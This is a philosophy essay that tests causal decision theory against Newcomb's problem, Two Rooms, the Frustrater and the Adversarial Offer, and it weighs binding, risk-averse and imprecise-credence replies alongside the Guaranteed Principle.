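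Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article that defends a rival to CDT, illustrates this with a story. Before the predictor arrives, a CDT agent pays $100 for an armed assistant who will threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the $1,000 behind. Later she unexpectedly gets the chance to pay another $100 to send him away. She accepts, even if she believes that the predictor foresaw this too and left the closed box empty. In that case she ends up with $800, instead of the $1,000 she would have had without hiring him. Arbital calls this a dynamic inconsistency because the agent at seven o'clock pays to take control away from the agent at eight o'clock, who then pays to get it back.

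A defender of CDT can answer that the two payments buy different things. At seven, hiring the guard makes it more likely that the predictor will put a million dollars in the box. At eight, dismissing him has no effect on the million and gets her another $1,000. Her desires haven't changed, and she has followed the same rule both times. She loses $200 only because the predictor foresaw the second offer and she didn't. If she had foreseen it, she would have seen that this guard was useless, because the predictor would know she was going to dismiss him. A guard binds her only if dismissing him costs more than $1,000, so an agent who foresees both offers will hire that kind of guard or none at all.

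This answer still leaves something odd about her behaviour. Arbital also describes an agent who follows CDT until seven o'clock and can then rewrite the way she makes decisions. She would want to take one box if the predictor examines her after seven, and both boxes if it examined her before seven, even if the predictor is equally accurate in both cases. The timing matters under CDT because her rewriting can influence only examinations that have not happened yet. Whether this distinction is arbitrary depends on whether one thinks influence is what matters in a decision, which was already in dispute.

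An agent who doesn't know whether she will ever meet a predictor may lose money by binding herself to one box just in case. Schwarz describes a problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the closed box only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge problem itself. Assuming that both predictors are perfect, having bound herself to one box in Newcomb's problem gains her $999,000 if she meets Newcomb's predictor and costs her $1,000,000 if she meets the demon. So she should bind herself only if she thinks she is more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor than the demon. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the world, and a CDT agent who believes it will also want to bind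 herself.

There is one version of the problem in which CDT doesn't pay at all. Neal argues that a predictor who is almost never wrong would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation is conscious, then she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she gives each a credence of 1/2 and cares about what the real person gets in either case. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put in the million, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing therefore does better under CDT, by

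½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

A CDT agent who accepts this reasoning expects to take one box and needs no guard. But this reasoning avoids the usual problem, in which the predictor has already filled the boxes when she chooses.

### The agent who could take only one box

Yudkowsky's agent in *Harmful Options* instead starts out bound to take only the closed box and is then allowed to take both. Whether a CDT agent should regret gaining this option depends on whether the predictor knew the offer was coming, which the example doesn't specify.

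We can separate what she can do from what the predictor expected her to be able to do, as with the ferry owner.

| | Predictor expected only one option | Predictor expected both options |
|---|---|---|
| She can take only the closed box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| She can also take both, and does | $991,000 | $11,000 |

If the contents are fixed and the offer surprises everyone, she moves down the left-hand column and gains $1,000. She has nothing to regret, and CDT conforms to the options principle. The same is true in the right-hand column. But if we compare an agent whom the predictor knew to have one option with an agent whom it knew to have two, we move from the top left to the bottom right, and the agent with two options is $979,000 worse off.

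Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds the same division with a different method. Sjölander imagines a policymaker who can settle which decision theory everyone follows, and asks which theory would make people richest on average. The answer depends on how much people's decision theory affects the forecast. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor forecasts two boxes if people follow CDT, minus the probability that it does so if they follow EDT. CDT does better when Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. If adopting CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-box forecast from 0.01 to 0.99, then Δ is 0.98 and EDT does better by 0.98 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, or $979,000. If the policymaker's intervention has no effect on the forecast, CDT does better by $1,000. These are the same two figures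 as before. The example supports Sjölander's argument that many claims about which theory does better in Newcomb's problem leave "better" undefined.

To use Newcomb's problem and the options principle against CDT, a critic needs the comparison in which the predictor foresaw the longer menu, since CDT passes the test in the other one. But in this comparison, the agent gains an option and also becomes less confident that the million is in the box, with her credence falling from 0.99 to 0.01. As with the ferry owner, neither the simple proof nor Spencer's principle therefore covers the comparison.

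The critic can answer that the credence falls only because a follower of CDT would use the new option. An EDT agent could have the longer menu, with the predictor's full knowledge, and still expect $990,000. This is true, but the ferry owner's rival also entered only because he knew that she would use her option to share the market, and that didn't show that sharing was a mistake. The critic would have to explain why taking both boxes is a mistake. If the explanation is that one-boxing is rational, the critic assumes what the argument was meant to prove, and the options principle adds nothing to it. Newcomb's problem is therefore an unclear test of the principle, even though it is the best-known case in which a CDT agent would pay to lose an option.

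### "Why aren't you rich?"

A more direct argument against taking both boxes, which doesn't involve menus, is that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Everyone can see this in advance. If taking both boxes were rational, the argument goes, the people who do it should end up richer.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't. Wells objects that a difference in opportunity explains the wealth better. Suppose an observer puts a million dollars in the closed box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. A blue-eyed woman who knows the colour of her eyes takes only the closed box every month, and a green-eyed woman takes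 both. The blue-eyed woman gets far richer, although she leaves $1,000 behind each time and the green-eyed woman could not have done any better. The difference in wealth comes from the opportunities the observer gave them. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan to look for a property that one-boxers tend to have, it too gives people with that property a better opportunity.

Wells still thinks that wealth can be evidence of rationality when people have equal opportunities. If a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, someone who always pays $3,000 for the box will end up poorer than someone who always takes it for free, because the first person chooses badly. The dispute is over whether one-boxers and two-boxers have equal opportunities in the relevant sense. In an imagined debate in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer complains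 that the one-boxer is comparing people who had different opportunities, and the one-boxer asks her which comparison would be fair. One difference between the cases is that a woman who knows her eye colour learns nothing about it by choosing, whereas a choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence of what the scan found. An EDT agent would therefore take both boxes from the observer but only one from the predictor, and will say that Wells's analogy omits the relevant feature.

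The best-known reply on behalf of CDT comes from the philosopher James Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), which Arbital quotes at length. In Joyce's version, a psychologist puts a million dollars in someone's bank account if he predicts that she will refuse a further $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and has the million, while Rachel takes the $1,000 and doesn't. Rachel says the psychologist knew she was the type to take the money, so he didn't give her the million. She says she took the $1,000 because it was all she was ever going to get.

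Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like Irene. Joyce thinks Rachel should say yes, because she would have been better off as the type who refuses. But it doesn't follow that Rachel should have refused. In wishing to be Irene's type, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

Rachel and Irene can each take $1,000 or refuse it, so "options" here can't mean the acts available to them, which are the same. Rachel envies Irene for making this choice with a million dollars already in her account. If Rachel could have that million too, she would still take the $1,000.

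Joyce's reply explains why Rachel might pay to bind herself without thinking that one-boxing is rational. Before the psychologist makes his prediction, she can get into Irene's position by becoming the type who refuses the money, and she should be willing to pay for that. After the prediction, refusing the money as Irene does would not get her the million. So Rachel can consistently wish to be in Irene's position and still take the money. This shows that someone can follow CDT in Newcomb's problem and regret being poor without having a reason to change their mind, but it doesn't show that CDT is correct.

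Arbital replies that Rachel takes the money only because she believes she cannot change her type. It argues that her reasoning determines which type she is, and that she could be the type who refuses if she saw herself as controlling it. Joyce can agree that her reasoning reveals her type and still deny that it gives her any control over what the psychologist found on Friday. This dispute, too, is about which connections between an act and the world should count when someone chooses.

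### Is the trouble only that she can't bind herself?

If CDT agents do badly because they can't commit themselves in advance, the fault may lie in their situation rather than in CDT. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne made a similar argument in 2004 about puzzles in which an agent makes infinitely many choices that are each reasonable but together lead to disaster. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, generalized their suggestion into the *Binding Principle*: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

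Meacham treats binding as an additional act, available now, that takes an agent straight to the outcome that following her plan would have produced. An agent who can bind herself therefore has more options than one who can't. Binding in this sense is different from having enough willpower to carry out any plan she makes. Willpower wouldn't help an agent who always follows CDT, because she can't carry out a plan once following it would violate CDT.

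This suggests a defence of the CDT agent who pays $979,000. She pays because she has no free way to bind herself. If she had one, she would use it before the forecast and keep her money. On this defence, her payment is excusable under the Binding Principle because it results from her limited abilities.

The Binding Principle is less favorable to CDT in a case from Meacham, where the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. Nothing she does can influence the forecast, so a CDT agent sees no point in binding herself to one box, even for free. She takes both boxes and probably gets only $1,000. Since she ends up poor even though she could have bound herself, the principle doesn't excuse her result, and the argument from riches stands. But she would never pay to lose an option, and would always pay up to $1,000 to keep the option of taking both boxes. An agent can therefore be open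 to the complaint that CDT makes people poor without being open to the complaint that it makes them pay for fewer options.

EDT agents also end up poor in some problems, and defenders of CDT have used this to weaken the argument from riches. In Arntzenius's example, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Either way, EDT tells her to bet on the Red Sox, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the series, while a CDT agent bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to gain $7.

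But an EDT agent who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing from the predictor. She could also commit to taking one box in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Under the Binding Principle, these cases no longer count against EDT, but the case in which the forecast is made before the agent's birth still counts against CDT. The principle therefore strengthens the main argument for EDT, although it seemed to protect both theories.

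Meacham still rejects this defence. He argues that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision from one who can't, so a theory's good advice in the first case would not excuse bad advice in the second.

Meacham compares this with a defence of CDT that relies on tossing coins. A man must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city it predicted he would choose. This produces *decision instability*, because leaning towards either city is evidence that the other would be safer. If he could choose by a coin toss that Death can't predict, he would have an even chance of survival and the instability would tend to disappear. But this doesn't help a man without such a coin. Meacham points out that omniscience would be useful too, yet we don't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

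He does accept a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't protect CDT, because some theories can avoid such results without binding. Meacham constructs one, cohesive decision theory. Roughly, it tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start, judging by the credences she had then. She only needs to follow this rule instead of CDT's when the time comes, which doesn't require an earlier plan or much willpower.

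If Meacham is right, a CDT agent can't excuse her payment just by saying she lacked a free way to bind herself. To show that the payment was irrational, a critic must still show that the alternative rule gives better advice overall. Meacham admits that his rule has counterintuitive results. Someone with a drinking problem who likes the company at a bar would do best to go and not drink, so the rule tells him to go, even though he believes he will probably start drinking once he arrives.

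## Two Rooms and the argument from a guaranteed payoff

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent pays to lose an option only before the predictor makes its forecast, while her payment can still influence what goes into the closed box. In 2021 Spencer published an argument against CDT based on a case in which she pays after the forecast, when she can no longer affect where the money is. Earlier critics had mostly described problems in which following CDT seems to be a mistake, and its defenders had mostly distrusted the intuitions behind them. Spencer hoped to avoid this dispute over intuitions by arguing from a principle.

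### The Frustrater

The argument builds on a problem that Spencer and Wells introduced. An agent may take either an envelope that she knows contains $40 or one of two closed boxes, A and B, which together contain $100. Yesterday a reliable predictor called the Frustrater predicted her choice. If it predicted that she would take one of the boxes, it put the $100 in the other. If it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

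| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| She takes B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| She takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells also give an everyday version. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. Each day one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, and she doesn't know which is which. She thinks commuters reason alike, so whichever highway she chooses, she should expect the other one to be faster.

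Let a, b and e be the agent's credences that the Frustrater forecast box A, box B and the envelope. CDT uses the same credences for every option, so

U(A) = 100b + 50e

U(B) = 100a + 50e

U(A) + U(B) = 100(a + b + e) = 100.

The envelope is worth $40. Whatever she believes about the forecast, the values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. CDT therefore recommends against the envelope, which is worth at least $10 less than that box. Spencer and Wells assume that she can't toss a coin to choose a box, or that the Frustrater would detect this and punish her. Otherwise, tossing a fair coin that the Frustrater couldn't predict would give her an expected $50.

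Which box CDT recommends depends on her credences, and these change as she deliberates. The man choosing between Aleppo and Damascus faced the same decision instability. Some defenders of CDT respond to this instability by describing how a rational agent would deliberate. Solomon (2025) sets out the procedure in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*. The agent works out which option looks best now, becomes a little more confident that she will choose it, adjusts her credences about the forecast to match, and repeats this until her credences stop changing. The man in Damascus ends up with a credence of 0.5 that he will go to each city, and is indifferent between them.

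In the Frustrater, leaning towards either box makes the other look better, and leaning towards the envelope makes both boxes look better than the envelope. The agent's credence that she will take the envelope therefore falls to zero. She ends up evenly divided between the boxes and values each at $50, although she knows that people who take a box usually find it empty.

Most people who hear the problem think she should take the $40. This may sound like the argument that one-boxers are richer, but the usual answer to that argument, that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem never had a chance at the million, doesn't work here. Borchert (2023) points out in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* that someone who takes the envelope typically chooses among $40, $50 and $50, while someone who takes a box typically chooses among $40, $0 and $100. The options add up to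 $140 in both cases, so it is hard to blame the box-taker's lower payoff on a lack of opportunity.

Spencer and Wells, who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, think the two problems also differ in what the agent can know. In Newcomb's problem she can know that she will take both boxes and that CDT recommends this. In the Frustrater she can't know both things about any option. If she knows she will take A, she should be confident that the money is in B. They conclude that CDT can't guide her choice here, and that she should follow CDT only when it can.

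A defender of CDT can reply that the agent will regret any choice she makes, including the envelope. Once she has settled on the envelope, she should expect each box to contain $50, and so expect to get $10 less than she could have. Someone moved by this reply may not be convinced by the intuition in favour of the envelope.

### From more options to a guarantee

By Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some sum to one that forces a smaller sum. With $40 and $35, we can derive it from the options principle in three steps:

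1. She strictly prefers a decision that forces $40 to one that forces $35, since more money is better.
2. Now add any other options to the decision that forces $40. By the options principle, she likes the longer menu at least as much as the shorter one.
3. By transitivity, she strictly prefers the longer menu, which guarantees $40, to the decision that forces $35.

Nothing depends on these particular sums, and any decision that guarantees n dollars is a decision that forces n dollars with some options added.

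The Guaranteed Principle applies only if the agent knows *which* option yields the money. In the example with two closed boxes and a predictor, she gave up her choice between the boxes for a sure $20, although one of them contained $100. This didn't violate the principle, because she couldn't tell which box held the $100. The Frustrater adds an option that she knows will yield money.

The guarantee also avoids a difficulty with using Newcomb's problem to test the options principle. In that problem, an agent with a longer menu has reason to think that the closed box is empty, so the option common to both menus is worth less to her. In Two Rooms, the envelope contains $40 whatever the Frustrater has forecast. A hostile predictor can at most make the added options worthless, and the agent can then ignore them.

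Spencer assumes that the agent is certain who and where she is, which rules out the story in which she suspects she is the predictor's simulation. Spencer also notes that the principle resembles causal dominance, so people who take one box in Newcomb's problem might reject the principle on similar grounds. A defender of CDT can't reject the principle on those grounds.

### Two Rooms

An agent must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 she gets $35. In Room 2 she faces the Frustrater, which yesterday predicted what she would take if she entered Room 2. She knows all of this.

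An agent can get only $35 in Room 1, while Room 2 guarantees $40, so by the Guaranteed Principle a rational agent strictly prefers Room 2. An EDT agent would enter Room 2 and take the envelope, but this does not show that EDT satisfies the principle in every problem.

An agent who always follows CDT, and knows that she does, is certain that she would take one of the boxes in Room 2. At the door, she cannot yet choose a box, so she predicts her later choice as she would any other event. If the Frustrater is almost never wrong, she is nearly certain that one box contains $100 and that she would take the other. Entering Room 2 is therefore worth about $0 to her, and she takes the $35.

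A weaker predictor has the same effect. In Spencer's example, her credence is 0.4 that A contains the $100, 0.4 that B does and 0.2 that each contains $50. If one box contains all the money, her chance of taking that box is 0.2. Entering Room 2 is then worth

0.4 × (0.2 × 100) + 0.4 × (0.2 × 100) + 0.2 × 50 = $26,

which is still less than $35.

To see how reliable the Frustrater has to be, suppose the agent is sure that one box contains the whole $100 and that, whichever box it is, she would take the empty one with probability r. Facing the Frustrater is then worth 100 × (1 − r) dollars, which is less than $35 when r is above 0.65.

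She would also pay to have the boxes removed. Suppose someone at the door offers to take both boxes out of Room 2 and leave the envelope, which would make the room worth $40 to her. If Room 1 is open, she would pay at most $5 for this, since she can have $35 there anyway. But if Room 1 is locked and she has to enter Room 2, she should pay at most 40 − 100 × (1 − r), or 100r − 60, dollars.

| Reliability (r) | Value of facing the Frustrater | Room she enters if both are open | Most she would pay to have the boxes removed if Room 1 is locked |
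|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $40 | Room 2 | $0 |
| 65% | $35 | Either | $5 |
| 80% | $20 | Room 1 | $20 |
| 90% | $10 | Room 1 | $30 |
| 99% | $1 | Room 1 | $39 |

If Room 1 were locked and she had to face a near-perfect Frustrater, she would pay almost $40 to have the boxes removed, leaving her with an envelope containing $40. If she were already in Room 2 and evenly divided between the boxes, she would value each at $50 and pay up to $10 to stop anyone from removing them.

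The explanations that excused the ferry owner and the agent in Newcomb's problem don't apply here. The Frustrater arranged the money yesterday, so removing the boxes deters nobody and doesn't influence a forecast. It also doesn't change her credences about what is in the boxes. The only assumption of the simple proof that fails is that she expects to choose well by her present judgment. At the door she would much rather take the envelope than a box, but she knows that she will take a box.

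Spencer thinks the agent can rationally prefer Room 1, given what she knows about herself, and that her mistake is being disposed to choose as CDT recommends in Room 2. Like the man with the lesion, she is protecting herself from her own bad choices. If CDT were true, a rational agent would follow it and know that she did. Such an agent violates the Guaranteed Principle, but rational agents don't violate it, so Spencer concludes that CDT is false.

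The argument starts from the Guaranteed Principle, not from the comparison with a lesion, to which a defender of CDT will object. To answer the argument, the defender must either show that some version of CDT would have the agent enter Room 2 or explain why a rational agent may violate the principle.

### Choosing the whole plan at the door

Suppose options could cover both stages. At the door she would then have four of them. If her credences about the boxes are even, CDT would value them like this:

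| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Enter Room 1 | $35 |
| Enter Room 2 and take A | $50 |
| Enter Room 2 and take B | $50 |
| Enter Room 2 and take the envelope | $40 |

If the agent could choose a plan at the door covering both the room and the box, she would enter Room 2, since the best plans all begin there, and she would satisfy the Guaranteed Principle. Some philosophers defend the view that such plans are options. Spencer answers that they are not, because at the door she can enter a room but can't yet take a box.

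Even if we allowed these options, they wouldn't help her much. She would enter Room 2 to take a box, the Frustrater would probably have predicted which one, and she would leave with nothing instead of $35. Schwarz makes a related point about sequences of choices with a predictor: a plan can come out best under CDT only if the agent believes she won't choose it. Once she decides to enter Room 2 and take A, she should expect A to be empty, so the plan no longer looks better than entering Room 1.

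In 2022, the philosopher Gerard Rothfus proposed a more careful version of this idea, which Solomon mentions as a possible way out for CDT. Rothfus traces the trouble in Two Rooms to CDT valuing present and future acts differently. A plan-based CDT can value both in the same way, and it then satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in this problem. But Rothfus also showed that valuing them alike isn't enough to satisfy the principle in every problem.

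One could also defend CDT by treating the agent at the door and the agent in the room as two players with different interests, each of whom chooses correctly. Spencer accepts this defence for Ahmed's Insurance, in which two choices that each seem rational together produce a loss, and so doesn't argue that CDT is false merely because its followers take $35 when a different sequence of choices would have ensured $40. But in Two Rooms, a conflict between the players can't explain why the earlier one stays out of Room 2. If both consider the boxes equally likely to contain the $100, both value every plan that begins in Room 2 above Room 1, as in the table.

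### A different way to calculate the value of entering

Some versions of CDT use a method called *imaging*. To find the value of an act, the agent considers each possible world in which she doesn't perform it and moves her credence in that world to the most similar worlds in which she does. So to find the value of entering Room 2 in Two Rooms, she moves her credence in the worlds where she enters Room 1 to worlds where she enters Room 2. This leaves open how much of that credence should go to worlds where she takes A and how much to worlds where she takes B.

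David Lewis's view of imaging divides her credence in proportion to how likely she already thinks she would be to take each box there, given how the money is arranged. If A contains the $100, nearly all of her credence goes to worlds in which she takes B, so imaging gives the same result as before. An editor suggested to Spencer dividing the credence equally between the two boxes instead, wherever the money is.

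The equal division makes Room 2 look better. Suppose the Frustrater is almost perfect and p is the agent's credence that she will enter Room 2. The worlds in which she already enters it are worth about $0, and the worlds moved there from Room 1 are worth $50 on average, because she finds the money in half of them. Entering Room 2 is then worth about $50 × (1 − p). When p is below 0.3, this is more than $35, so she leans towards entering, which raises p and lowers the room's value. She settles at p = 0.3, where both rooms are worth $35.

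She is then indifferent between the rooms, but the Guaranteed Principle requires her to strictly prefer Room 2. The equal division is also hard to justify. It implies that the Frustrater predicts almost perfectly in the worlds where she was going to enter anyway and no better than chance in the others.

### A cautious follower of CDT

Solomon argues that the envelope appeals to us because it is safe. The usual form of CDT is indifferent between a sure gain and a gamble with the same expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows an agent to care about risk itself, and a follower of CDT can adopt it. On this theory, an option is worth its worst outcome plus each possible improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the agent's credence that she will do at least that well. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which reduces the weight of any improvement she isn't sure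 of.

Suppose she has credence 0.5 that the Frustrater forecast the envelope and 0.25 for each box. If she takes A, the worst outcome is $0. She has a 0.75 chance of getting at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of getting $100, so A is worth

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25.

B is worth the same and the envelope is worth $40, so she takes the envelope. Solomon doesn't say whether this sort of caution is rational. If it is, defenders of CDT can build it into their theory. If it isn't, they can dismiss the envelope's appeal as a familiar mistake. Solomon concedes that the second answer doesn't obviously explain why Room 1 seems like a bad choice, so only the first is much use against Two Rooms.

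Solomon also concedes that a cautious agent will prefer a box if she is sure enough that the Frustrater forecast the envelope. She is then confident that each box holds $50, so taking one is hardly a gamble. With r(p) = p² and the rest of her credence divided evenly, she prefers a box once she is more than about 77% sure. If she deliberates in the step-by-step way with a 90% reliable Frustrater, Solomon calculates that she ends up indifferent among all three options. Her credence that she will take the envelope is then about 0.85, with about 0.07 for each box.

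Solomon infers that such an agent would expect to get $40 in Room 2 and would therefore enter it. This doesn't follow, because she still has about a 15% chance of taking a box, which will usually be empty. Her average winnings in Room 2 are about $35.20, barely more than the $35 in Room 1. If she is cautious inside the room, she should also be cautious when deciding whether to enter it. Her chance of getting at least $40 is about 0.87, so entering is worth only about 40 × 0.87², or roughly $30, to her. She therefore chooses Room 1 and violates the Guaranteed Principle. If the Frustrater is almost perfect, entering is worth about $24 to her.

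More caution can help an agent settle on the envelope and enter Room 2. An agent with r(p) = p⁵ who faces a 90% reliable Frustrater, for example, values each box at less than $40 even when she is sure that she will take the envelope. But if the Frustrater is never wrong, an agent who is sure that she will take the envelope is also sure that each box contains $50, and no degree of caution makes a sure $40 better than a sure $50. Risk aversion may well explain why people like the envelope, but it defends CDT against Two Rooms only when the agent is very cautious and the predictor is fallible.

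### An agent without exact credences

CDT needs the agent's credences about the forecast to establish that one of the boxes is worth at least $50, and Borchert doubts that she should have exact ones. Suppose a container is full of coloured balls, exactly three of which are blue, and one of those three has a red spot. If someone draws a ball and tells us that it is blue, our credence that it has a spot should be 1/3. If we don't know its colour, we have almost no basis for a credence. Similarly, the agent can learn from the Frustrater's record how likely it is to have forecast A *if* she takes A, but not how likely it is to have forecast A. Without that credence, CDT can't calculate what the boxes are worth, so it makes no recommendation and therefore doesn't recommend against the envelope.

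One might object that whatever exact credences we give the agent, one of the boxes beats the envelope. Borchert answers with an example in which an agent can have $10 for certain, or bet on one of two possibilities for $11 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. Whichever possibility is actual, one of the bets pays more than $10, but neither does so in both cases, and taking the $10 is sensible. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the same option, taking both boxes, comes out ahead for every credence the agent might have, so someone who accepts Borchert's view can still take both boxes.

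Borchert grants that CDT doesn't endorse the envelope on this view, but doesn't think it a serious fault if a theory gives no verdict when the evidence is thin. In Two Rooms, however, the Guaranteed Principle requires the agent to prefer Room 2, so she needs a further rule for choosing without exact credences. Borchert considers Γ-Maximin, which ranks each option by the lowest expected value it has on any of the credences her evidence allows. This might be as low as $0 for a box, but it is $40 for the envelope. An agent who knows at the door that she will follow this rule can expect to take the envelope, so she should enter Room 2.

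But if she knows she will take the envelope, she has good evidence that the Frustrater forecast it. She then has reason to be confident that each box contains $50, and CDT again recommends taking a box. Borchert answers that the agent shouldn't treat her credences about what she will choose as reasons for or against choosing it. "I will probably take A, so I should take B" looks like a bad way to reason. But Borchert lets her use forecasts of *later* choices, as when someone decides not to phone her mother because she expects to say something mean. So at the door the agent may count on taking the envelope, but once she is in the room she must set that forecast aside.

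Of the replies so far, this one does best in Two Rooms, but it has a serious drawback. The agent has to disregard evidence about where the money is because that evidence comes from her knowledge of herself. Borchert also notes that Γ-Maximin seems to lead people to refuse new information in some cases, and calls this a challenge for the rule. This fault is awkward here because refusing free information is much like paying to have fewer options.

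### Joyce on picking a box

James Joyce defended CDT against problems like the Frustrater in a 2018 chapter. Gallow explains Joyce's view in a review of the book, *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, using a choice between two vials, one of which contains a lethal poison. An evil genius whose predictions are right 60% of the time put the poison in the vial she predicted the agent would drink. For a tiny fee, the agent can instead choose by tossing a coin, which the genius can't predict.

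Joyce holds that she should deliberate until she is equally likely to choose either vial. Each then seems to carry a 50% risk, the same as the coin, so she shouldn't pay the fee. She then "picks" a vial, which for Joyce means selecting among equally good options by a process that doesn't respond to their value. She can't *choose* the left vial for a reason, because leaning towards it would make the right one look safer. Borchert reports that in the Frustrater, the same view leaves the agent evenly divided between A and B.

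CDT's advice changes if the decision has two stages. Suppose the agent must first decide whether to use the coin, and picks a vial later only if she declines it. Her later pick carries a 60% risk of poison, so CDT recommends paying the fee. Joyce suggests that people who want to pay in the one-stage problem are confusing it with this one. Spencer and Wells observe a similar change in the Frustrater, where CDT recommends the envelope if the agent must take it or give it up before choosing between the boxes. They reply that this is a different decision, and that the original problem remains a counterexample.

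Joyce's suggestion may weaken the intuition that the agent should take the envelope, but Two Rooms doesn't depend on that intuition. It already has two stages, and on Joyce's own account the agent at the door should expect her pick to go badly, and so should take the $35. A defender who follows Joyce therefore has to reject the Guaranteed Principle. The defender could perhaps say that picking isn't rational choice, so an agent who avoids it is protecting herself from something like the lesion. But on Joyce's view both boxes are among the best options in Room 2, so the agent fully expects to end up with one of the best options, which is all Spencer requires of a rational agent.

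In both versions of the poison case, the agent deliberates before she picks, and she knows that her pick is 60% likely to kill her. Gallow, a self-described lapsed causal decision theorist, also asks why, if this is a reason to avoid picking when the decision has two stages, it isn't a reason when the decision has one. Joyce can say that picking between the vials is not itself an option in the one-stage problem, where the options are the left vial, the right vial and the coin. Gallow finds it hard to see why that should matter to someone who is about to pick between the vials.

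### Both boxes and the envelope

Someone who finds these replies unconvincing could give up CDT and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Gallow have each developed a theory on which an agent should take both boxes there and the envelope in the Frustrater. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer argue that both theories face difficulties when the problems are changed slightly.

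Gallow's theory compares how much the agent would expect to have lost by each choice once she had settled on it. If she settles on a box, she expects it to be empty, so she expects to have lost the $40 in the envelope. If she settles on the envelope, she expects each box to hold $50, so she expects to have lost $10. The theory therefore recommends the envelope. But if the boxes contain $200 in total, with $100 in each if the Frustrater forecast the envelope, then she expects to have lost $60 if she settles on the envelope, and the theory recommends a box. This is odd, because whichever box she takes is as likely to be empty as before.

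We can turn this into a version of Two Rooms by letting her either take a $40 envelope at once or face the larger problem, where the same envelope is still available. Borchert and Spencer show that, on some plausible assumptions about her credences, Gallow's theory would also lead her to prefer fewer options, since she would take the envelope at once.

Spencer's own theory recommends taking the envelope even when the boxes contain $200, but its recommendation is strange when Borchert and Spencer combine that problem with a version of Newcomb's. The agent may now take either box, take the envelope for free, or pay $20 for it. As before, one predictor has arranged the $200 against her. A second predictor added $40 to the envelope and to each box if it predicted that she would pay.

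Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should refuse to pay, because paying can't cause the extra $40 to appear. Someone who takes the envelope in the Frustrater should not take a box here either, because the boxes are still arranged against her. Together, these judgments favour taking the envelope without paying. EDT and Spencer's theory recommend paying the $20, while CDT and Gallow's theory recommend taking a box.

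## Paying to avoid an offer from a seller who can predict you

In Two Rooms, an agent who follows CDT still goes home with $35, which is bad only in comparison with the $40 she could have had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a problem in which an agent who follows CDT loses money she already had to someone else. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an agent who plans to take both boxes expects the closed one to be empty, so she won't pay more than $1,000 to play, and at that price she can't lose money. A problem in which CDT agents hand over their own money may also be more likely to arise, because whoever receives the money has a reason to set it up.

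### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she thought he would not buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. The buyer cares only about money and is risk-neutral. He has no way of choosing at random that she couldn't foresee. The table shows what he gains or loses.

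| | Forecast: box 1 | Forecast: box 2 | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| He buys box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| He buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This is close to the Frustrater, with walking away in place of the envelope. An onlooker can easily work out how buyers do. Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw this and left it empty. On average he gets

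0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25.

EDT uses the same calculation, so it recommends buying neither box.

CDT uses the buyer's credences about the forecast, and keeps them the same whatever he does. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that the seller forecast box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 contains money unless she forecast box 1, so its chance of containing money is p₂ + p₀. For box 2 the chance is p₁ + p₀. Together these come to

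p₁ + p₂ + 2p₀ = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1.

At least one box therefore has at least an even chance of containing $3, so buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Walking away is worth nothing, so CDT recommends buying a box. The seller makes an average of $0.25 per sale.

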